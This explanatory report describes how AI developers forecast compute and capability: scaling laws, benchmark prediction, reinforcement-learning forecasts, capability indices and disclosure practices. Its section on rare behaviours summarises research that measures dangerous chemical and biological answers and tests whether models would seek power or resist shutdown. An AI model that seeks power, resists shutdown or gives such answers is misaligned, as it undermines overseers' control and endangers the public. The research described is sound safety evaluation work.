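# How AI developers forecast and report trends in capability and compute

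## What do AI developers forecast, and who sees the results?

AI developers are the companies that train large AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. They mainly forecast how capable their next models will be and how much computing power ("compute") they will need to train and run them. They need these forecasts because they order chips and data centres years before they can use them, and because a safeguard against a dangerous ability helps most if it is ready when the ability arrives. Some forecasts stay inside the company. Others reach regulators, investors or the public, usually mixed in with figures that are not forecasts.

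### Measurements, forecasts, targets and commitments

A number in a developer's announcement can be any of four things.

- A measurement records what the developer observed. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' running time for every workday of human labour. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps on its own.)
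- A forecast states what the developer expects. In the same post OpenAI wrote that the overall pace of research "likely won't keep pace" with figures like that one, because research has many possible bottlenecks.
- A target states what the developer is aiming at. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.
- A commitment is something the developer has promised or signed. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on computing from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

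Measurements, forecasts, targets and commitments fail in different ways. A measurement is wrong if the developer miscounted, and a forecast is wrong if events turn out differently. A developer can miss a target without having predicted anything, and it still has to meet a commitment that was based on a mistaken forecast.

In practice the kinds overlap. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a target of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and in September 2026 it announced that it had met the target, by its own definition and measurements. By "intern" it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported in the announcement that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

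Commitments also vary in how binding they are. Anthropic has pledged at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases and must pay much of that no matter how little customers use its models, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). But either side can end Anthropic's contract for computing from SpaceX with 90 days' notice, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute*.

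### Two meanings of "compute"

Developers use the word "compute" for two quantities with different units. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Compute capacity is the hardware a company can use at a given time, which determines the rate at which it can do arithmetic. Companies often state capacity as the electrical power the hardware draws, in gigawatts. Amazon's side of the April deal, for instance, is up to 5 gigawatts.

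A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts. It needs only the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. For a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting. Running a token forward through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, costs about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

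C ≈ 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula, with P in place of N, in its guidelines for developers under the EU's AI Act. One of its examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The larger model above takes almost 500 times as much compute.

Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N in the formula 6ND has to count just the active ones. The formula covers only the training passes, but for the most powerful models the Commission also wants developers to count the compute used to make private synthetic training data, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, all 100 count. Developers don't have to count evaluations or failed experiments. Two careful people could draw these lines differently, so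 it's unsurprising that the Commission accepts an estimate within 30% of the true figure.

A second formula from the guidelines connects the two meanings of "compute". Training compute equals the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times each chip's peak speed, times the share of that speed they reach. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the Commission gives a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 50%. At that rate, a training run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 840,000 chip-days, or twelve weeks on 10,000 chips. Anthropic's SpaceX contract covers about 300 megawatts and roughly 220,000 chips. If those chips all performed like H100s and did nothing else, they would complete the run in under four days.

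A developer would rarely use all its capacity for training, though, because it also runs smaller experiments and answers customers' requests. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn's account of the prospectus. The split can also change within days. In August 2026, OpenAI put new security restrictions on a model called Astra, and the chips allotted to Astra-class work in one set of training workloads fell by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A figure in gigawatts therefore gives only an upper limit on what a company will train.

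### Why one benchmark is not enough

Capability has no unit like the FLOP and is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark can distinguish between models only within a certain range of capability. Every model scores near zero while the tasks are far too hard, and once models can do nearly all of them ("saturation"), better models have little room to score higher. Models can move through that range quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing results on which AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and which they had saturated fifteen months later. Forecasters can't extend that trend into the following year. A harder test can replace the old one, but a score of 40% on each reflects a different level of capability, so the two sets of scores don't form a single trend.

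Saturation has become a practical problem for the benchmarks that matter most for forecasting. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) recommends that developers report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of research and programming work, but warns in a footnote that the strongest models may be close to saturating both. Developers who want a longer trend therefore use a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, or a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time.

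### Short range and long range

Short-range forecasts cover the next training run or the next few months. By the time a run begins, its developer has planned most of it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what a company already knows at that point: the expected start and end dates, the expected compute in FLOP, the expected capability of the model, and whether that capability will come near a risk threshold. Scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, data or parameters) imply rough proportions between these items, so a company that announced a very large run and a modest model would need to explain the mismatch. Belfield acknowledges that surprises still happen during training and wants developers to watch for them throughout the run.

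AI developers rely most on short-range forecasts when deciding when to prepare safeguards. In a survey answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI grouped models "forecasted to reach" its top risk level with models that had already reached it. Anthropic asked its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could stand in for a junior researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that models had by then saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. A survey of a company's own employees is weak evidence, but Anthropic could no longer settle the question with benchmarks.

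Purchases of computing depend on long-range forecasts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists $417 billion of computing contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and run for one to twenty years, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. By 10 November, when Anthropic amended the filing, its purchase and lease obligations stood at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The rest is a bet on demand in later years, and so on how good the models will be by then. Many of Anthropic's customers have made no similar commitment and can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

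Research plans also look years ahead, but their long-range figures tend to be targets that a company can organise its teams around, such as OpenAI's date of March 2028. Fundraising uses both short-range and long-range forecasts. Anthropic's fundraising materials reportedly forecast about $10.9 billion of revenue for the second quarter of 2026, and the prospectus later gave the result as $11.6 billion. For the longer term, the company gave only a direction: "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time". The quarterly forecast could be checked within months, but the longer-term one can't be checked yet and may be too vague to ever prove very wrong.

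### The four audiences

A company's staff and board are closest to its forecasts. Belfield argues that reporting before training would be little extra work for companies because they already have the dates, the compute estimate and the plans on file. Anthropic lets technical employees across the company read the full text of its risk reports, which set out the dangers of its models and the evidence for its judgment, while outsiders get a redacted version. It is harder to tell how much boards see. Charnock and colleagues count board members among the people whom better reporting on internal models would reassure, which suggests that board members don't necessarily get all the information.

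Regulators receive less information, mostly in confidence and mostly about risk. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies what a developer should disclose about those models, so a regulator may get an assessment without the numbers it is based on.

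Investors mostly see financial information about compute. Anthropic's 318-page prospectus covers what the company owes, what it spent and how its supply of computing could fail. Its forecasts are cautiously worded and give no figures. For example, Anthropic expects data centres set up for its own use to "represent a growing share" of its investment in compute.

Developers mostly give the public measurements rather than forecasts, and they give them late. A developer typically publishes a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, when it releases the model. Anthropic adds a redacted risk report every three to six months. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published figures on work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to follow three things: how much AI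 research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer divides its compute. All three describe the present, and the proposal leaves out the expected compute and capability of the next training run, which Belfield would like companies to share with governments or the public.

Developers have reasons to keep their compute plans private. A rival who knew the dates and size of a training run could work out roughly when the model would appear, how good it would be and what it cost, and could change its own plans to release first. Charnock and colleagues also see a risk to everyone else, because if one company revealed that it was moving compute towards internal research, others might speed up in response. Neither concern rules out telling a regulator in confidence. The concern about rivals also fades once the model is released, so publishing after a short delay is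 better than not publishing at all.

### Models the public has not seen

Even a complete account of released models would not keep the public up to date, because developers use models inside the company first. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, often before or without public release. Many writers restrict the term to models that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can also use it. Their definition is better for judging risk, but unreleased models matter most for the gap between what a company knows and what outsiders know.

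Developers keep models internal for varying lengths of time before announcing or releasing them, if they release them at all. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement in April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, reports that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the world's leading school mathematics competition and planned to hold it back for months. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that appeared stronger than its best public model and that it did not intend to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). SiliconANGLE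 reported that staff were already using it heavily to write software and generate training data, though Anthropic judged it a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been.

Part of the delay is time for safety testing, which few people would want to shorten. Meanwhile, though, people who extrapolate from released models may be trying to forecast something that the developer's staff can already measure. Nolan (2026), for example, reported on 26 March that a data leak had revealed the existence of Mythos, and Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a model that marked "a step change" in performance.

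## How do developers predict a model's performance before training it?

Before training a large model, developers train much smaller ones in the same way and extend the trend in their results to the planned size. The quantity they predict best is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

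### Fitting a scaling law

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train a series of small models, each with more compute than the last, using the methods and data planned for the large one.
2. Fit a curve to their final losses. The usual formula is L(C) = E + aC^(−b).
3. Put the compute of the planned run into the formula and write down the predicted loss.
4. Train the large model and compare its loss with the prediction.

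Here C is training compute in FLOP, and L(C) is the final loss of a model trained with that much compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a developer uses, because text is partly unpredictable. The other term, aC^(−b), is the reducible loss. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent b sets how quickly it falls as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor, 10^(−b).

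Suppose the reducible loss is 1.00 for the smallest model and 0.80 for a model with ten times the compute. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 0.80, so b is about 0.097. After three more tenfold increases, the reducible loss is 0.80 × 0.80³ ≈ 0.41. The developer should expect a loss of E + 0.41 from a model with 10,000 times the compute of the smallest one.

If the true factor is 0.82, the difference after one step is only 2.5%, which random variation between small runs could hide. After four steps, the reducible loss is 0.82⁴ ≈ 0.45, about 10% above the forecast. Reaching the forecast 0.41 would take roughly three times the planned compute. The error is much smaller as a share of the total loss. If E is 1.5, the model reaches 1.95 instead of 1.91, a miss of about 2%. A forecast that a developer reports as accurate to within a percent or two can therefore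 still correspond to a large error in compute.

The largest of the small runs matter most because they are closest in compute to the target run. The interactive tool *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* lets readers leave them out of a fit. Predictions for runs of 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP get worse when the fit stops at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and removing still more runs makes the fit collapse.

Small departures from the original training recipe also matter. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes a scaling law that its developers froze and then applied to a new set of runs based on Qwen3.5, a Chinese open model. The new runs used more tokens per parameter than the small models had, and a different schedule at the start of training. The average error was only 1.02%, but the law predicted too high a loss for every run, so averaging over more runs wouldn't have removed the error.

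### From one formula to two variables

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The paper's formula for compute had no term for irreducible loss (E), so each tenfold increase in compute cut the whole loss by about 11%, though the paper noted that the trend had to flatten eventually. It also concluded that developers should spend most of any additional compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger.

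Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, after training over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and training data should grow equally, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, whatever its length. This made short runs look worse than necessary, and so made extra data look less useful. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also much smaller.

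Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with two variables:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from having a finite model, and the third is the loss from having finite data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. If the developer divides a compute budget C ≈ 6ND between model size and data to minimize loss, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Both terms then shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and the formula reduces to L(C) = E + aC^(−b), with b = αβ/(α+β). The simple formula thus assumes a good split between size and data at every scale.

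To test their result, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks, which is strong evidence for the general advice. The exact numbers were less certain. One of their three fitting methods put the best size for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters instead of about 70 billion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication that partly reconstructed their data, later disputed the confidence intervals around the estimates.

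### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on internal company code that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI used the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is training compute, and b is negative. It fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using partial results from the run. A graph in the report shows GPT-4's actual loss on the curve.

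OpenAI also predicted a task score, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The task was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. For each problem the company took the logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and then averaged over problems:

−mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here α and k are fitted positive constants. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

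The logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI could use this method only on problems that every small model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The method could forecast how reliably GPT-4 would do things that small models occasionally managed, but not whether it would gain abilities they lacked altogether, which are the ones a safety team would most want to know about in advance.

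OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task on which performance is hard to predict. The task is to judge whether a bet was worth making when its outcome went against the odds. Performance had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier curve would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Meta's two-step method

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta predicted benchmark scores from training compute in two steps. Meta's small runs used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. The planned model would use 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3,800 times as much as the largest of these.

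Meta first used the small runs to choose the model's size. At each compute budget, it trained models of several sizes, fitted a parabola to their losses and took its lowest point. Extending the trend in those lowest points suggested 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion. The parabolas were flatter at larger budgets, so a slightly different model size would have little effect on the loss.

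It then forecast the scores:

1. From compute to likelihood. Meta measured how probable each small model found the correct answer to a benchmark question, and fitted a straight line between compute and the negative logarithm of that probability.
2. From likelihood to accuracy. It fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near the score from guessing, rises and levels off. Here it added the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs.

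The intermediate step is useful because small models often score little better than chance on hard multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy then shows no trend, even though the probability they assign to the right answer may already be rising. Meta included results from the Llama 2 models, which were further up the S-curve, so it didn't have to estimate the curve's shape from weak models alone.

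On ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, the method slightly underestimated the final model's performance, which is a good result for such a long extrapolation. But the second step assumes that a Llama 2 model and a Llama 3 model with the same likelihood will have about the same accuracy, even though Meta had changed the data and the way it split text into tokens. The report plots the forecast only for ARC Challenge.

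### Does a smooth loss give predictable scores?

The main objection to these methods is that a developer can predict a model's loss almost perfectly and still not know what the model will be able to do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On each of the others, scores either got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy, or showed no trend.

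They also found that seemingly minor choices could change the results. On CoQA, a question-answering benchmark, one training dataset looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on code. They also compared ten tasks that two studies had in common. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other, where the setup differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

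The 39% figure doesn't show that 61% of abilities are unpredictable, though. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score fitted a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted sudden S-shaped improvement as irregular, although Meta's method is designed to fit S-curves. Some trends were also missing because of how the experiments were set up. On the benchmark BoolQ, for example, one study's models covered too narrow a range of losses for a trend to appear. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better techniques may overcome the difficulties. Their finding is still a good reason to test each task before relying on a forecast for it.

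Later evidence suggests that a loss forecast can roughly predict how strong a model will be and still be useless for choosing between two similar recipes. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs with different model sizes and data strategies all fell on a single rising or falling curve for each task when results were plotted against loss, though the largest model had only 600 million parameters. In the Qwen3.5 runs in *ArchSpace*, the recipe with the lowest loss and two alternatives had losses within about 0.3% of one another, yet on each benchmark in the comparison, one of the two alternatives did best.

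Benchmark scores are hard to predict partly because of how they are calculated from probabilities. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice tests to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. A model can assign more probability to the right answer and still get the question wrong, because one wrong option gained even more. A forecast based only on the right answer's probability will miss this. Long tasks are also hard to predict because a small gain in reliability per step can greatly increase the overall success rate. If a task has 20 steps and all must succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 95% triples the success rate, from 12% to 36%.

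One reply is to forecast a finer-grained measure and convert it into a score afterwards. *Universal scaling law* (2026) does this with the quantity

ln((acc − f) / (1 − acc))

where acc is accuracy and f is the score a model gets by guessing. With four options f is 0.25. An accuracy of 40% then becomes −1.39 and an accuracy of 85% becomes +1.39. The transformation stretches out the two ends of the scale, where raw accuracy barely moves, and the transformed scores follow a power law on the HellaSwag benchmark.

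Another method is the model ladder, a series of small models that a developer trains specifically to forecast task performance. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) uses a ladder to predict the loss on a task's answers from compute, and then accuracy from that loss, much as Meta did. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) skips the loss step and fits accuracy directly against compute.

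These methods work best on tasks with a fixed set of answers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that task-specific losses need such a set, and that it is unclear whether they track the performance people care about. Tasks such as writing a large program or running an experiment have no single correct answer whose probability a developer could measure.

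*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a simple formula to predict scores. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws. However, the network requires a record of how accuracy has changed during the run, so it is more useful for forecasting the rest of a run than for deciding whether to start one.

### Forecasts for reinforcement learning

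The forecasts described so far cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what earns a reward. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI increased the compute for this stage more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. A forecast that covers only pretraining therefore misses a growing part of what makes a model capable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also notes that later training produces large differences between models with similar compute.

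Khatri and colleagues, several of them at Meta, proposed a sigmoid in place of the power law:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after reinforcement learning with compute C, and R₀ is the share that succeed before it. A is the success rate the method would reach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. Suppose R₀ is 0.20, A is 0.60, B is 1 and C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). The success rate is then 0.40 after 10,000 GPU-hours, 0.50 after 30,000 and 0.56 after 90,000.

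In the largest test, researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The model's performance followed the forecast closely. A larger model also followed its forecast closely when they extended the curve from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. Three repeated runs gave a margin of error of about ±0.02 on the predicted performance ceiling.

This forecast extrapolated much less far than the GPT-4 forecast, only two or three times beyond its data compared with 10,000 times for OpenAI's. Its data also came from the first part of the run it was predicting, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but is much less useful for deciding whether to start one. Khatri and colleagues measured success on held-out problems from the same mathematics dataset they trained on, and did not settle how well the gains carry over to other tasks. The fitted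 ceiling also depends on the training recipe. It rose from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the margin of error, when they did the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that a short run covers only the early part of the S-curve, which isn't enough to reliably predict where the curve will level off. The paper therefore fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute. It also reports that pretraining loss predicts performance after a lot of reinforcement learning better than it predicts performance before any. If that holds for large models, developers could make a rough forecast before reinforcement learning begins. But only the smallest models the paper discusses, with 20 million parameters, had enough data to fit the full S-curve.

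Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both the S-curve and the straight line. The forecasts stayed accurate up to about twice the compute in mathematics and were noisier in coding and planning. They also trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on identical mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse, so even a perfect forecast of their mathematics performance would have been little help in predicting those results.

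Google DeepMind researchers have extrapolated much further in a simpler setting. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games and made accurate predictions for runs with up to 100 times the compute. The average game score did not extrapolate well, so they ranked agents with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, based on how often one agent outscored another on the same game levels. These ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. But in one game, the best model size fell as compute increased over part of the compute range, and the researchers argue against expecting scaling laws for every environment.

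Developers' own runs are now far larger than the published tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips. If all the chips ran the whole time, that is about seven million GPU-hours, 70 times the largest run by Khatri and colleagues, which used older hardware. Reflection AI saw no sign of a plateau. If performance follows an S-curve, the model was still well below its ceiling, but the result doesn't show how high that ceiling is.

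### Forecasting rare behaviours

Developers need to forecast a model's rare failures as well as its average ability. A test may cover a few thousand queries, while a popular model handles billions a day. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a dangerous answer to each query, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly produce no such answer. Over a million queries, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

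*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a way to find warning signs among queries that have so far produced only safe answers. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model shows a particular behaviour when answering it. Developers can estimate this probability by having the model answer the query many times, or sometimes calculate it directly from the model's output probabilities. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the method forecasts the highest one in a larger set of queries.

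Let p(n) be the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries. The method assumes that −ln p(n) falls as a power of n, the same pattern as a scaling law but with queries in place of compute. Statisticians use the same approach to estimate extremes such as floods. Suppose −ln p(n) is 10 for 100 queries and 7 for 1,000. The worst of the 100 queries then succeeds about once in 22,000 tries, and the worst of the 1,000 about once in 1,100. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p(n) by 0.7, so the forecast is 4.9 for 10,000 queries, or one success in about 130 tries, and 3.4 for 100,000, or one in about 31. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set.

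They tried this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all their combinations of test and deployment sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, although a model's answers may not match what it would do in practice.

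A forecast within a factor of ten is accurate enough to warn a developer of a coming problem, but not to set a precise safety limit. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, but real attackers change their approach when one fails, so the worst real query may be of a kind the test didn't include.

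Several papers improve parts of the method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probabilities of individual rare events more precisely, which could give the forecast better inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) splits 7,725 harmful queries into a test set (30%) and a simulated deployment set (70%), then uses the test set to predict the worst cases in the deployment set. The predictions match the results well, but the deployment set is only slightly more than twice the size of the test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast.

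OpenAI uses a different technique, deployment simulation, which estimates how common a behaviour will be by running a model on prompts like those it will receive in use. This works for reasonably frequent behaviours, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that it loses resolution when behaviours are rare enough, which is when a method like the one from Jones and colleagues is most needed.

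### What developers still publish

In its 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute from the report, citing competition and safety. The report's graphs set GPT-4's compute to 1 and show the smaller models' compute as fractions of that. Readers can see that the forecast of GPT-4's performance worked, but without absolute compute figures they can't use the curve to forecast the performance of other models.

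Developers that release their models' weights tend to share more about how they predict performance. Reflection AI reports that it trained a series of models with about 300 million to 6 billion parameters before training Beam, which uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token. It fitted the same formula as OpenAI to the smaller models' results.

Marin, a project that trains models in the open, publishes forecasts before the results are in. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the project predicted the final loss of the largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion parameters and used 10²³ FLOP, to within 0.2% from runs with 300 times less compute. Marin also used a two-step method to forecast performance on three benchmarks. In spring 2026 it registered a predicted loss of 2.252 for another run of 10²³ FLOP (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*), and the model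 finished with a lower loss. Because Marin had published the number first, it couldn't adjust the curve afterwards to fit the result. Its runs are small by the standards of the leading companies, though. Meta used about 380 times as much compute for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

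## How do developers measure a capability trend and extend it into the future?

Developers use scaling laws to forecast the results of a training run they have already planned. Scaling laws help much less with later models, because nobody yet knows how developers will train them. To forecast those models, developers measure how fast models have improved so far and extend the trend. Single benchmarks saturate too soon for this, so developers use capability indices and time horizons.

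### How a capability index works

The best-documented example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI publishes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its researchers took part. The method gives each model one number, its ability, and each benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. A logistic (S-shaped) curve connects them:

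score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, because a model then tends to either fail or pass nearly all of them.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 2. Model A took only the easy benchmark and scored 73%. Model B took only the hard one and scored 27%. Turning the formula around gives

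C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

so A has an ability of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and B an ability of 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. B is a full unit better despite its lower score. The formula also predicts the results of the tests they didn't take: B would score about 95% on the easy benchmark, and A about 5% on the hard one.

Scores from models tested on both benchmarks are used to estimate the benchmarks' relative difficulty. If a third model scored 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one, the hard one must be two units more difficult. In practice, Ho and colleagues estimate all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They leave out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because those models do little to link one benchmark to another.

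Only differences on the scale are meaningful. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an early test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 in its public index.

The calculation uses no dates or compute figures, so a steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the public scale, Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year. Extending the 14-point trend from Claude Fable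 5's score of 162.5 in June 2026 would give about 176 in June 2027.

The individual scores are less precise than they look. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at 14 points a year. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data and refits the model. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier data but is slightly behind in the later data.

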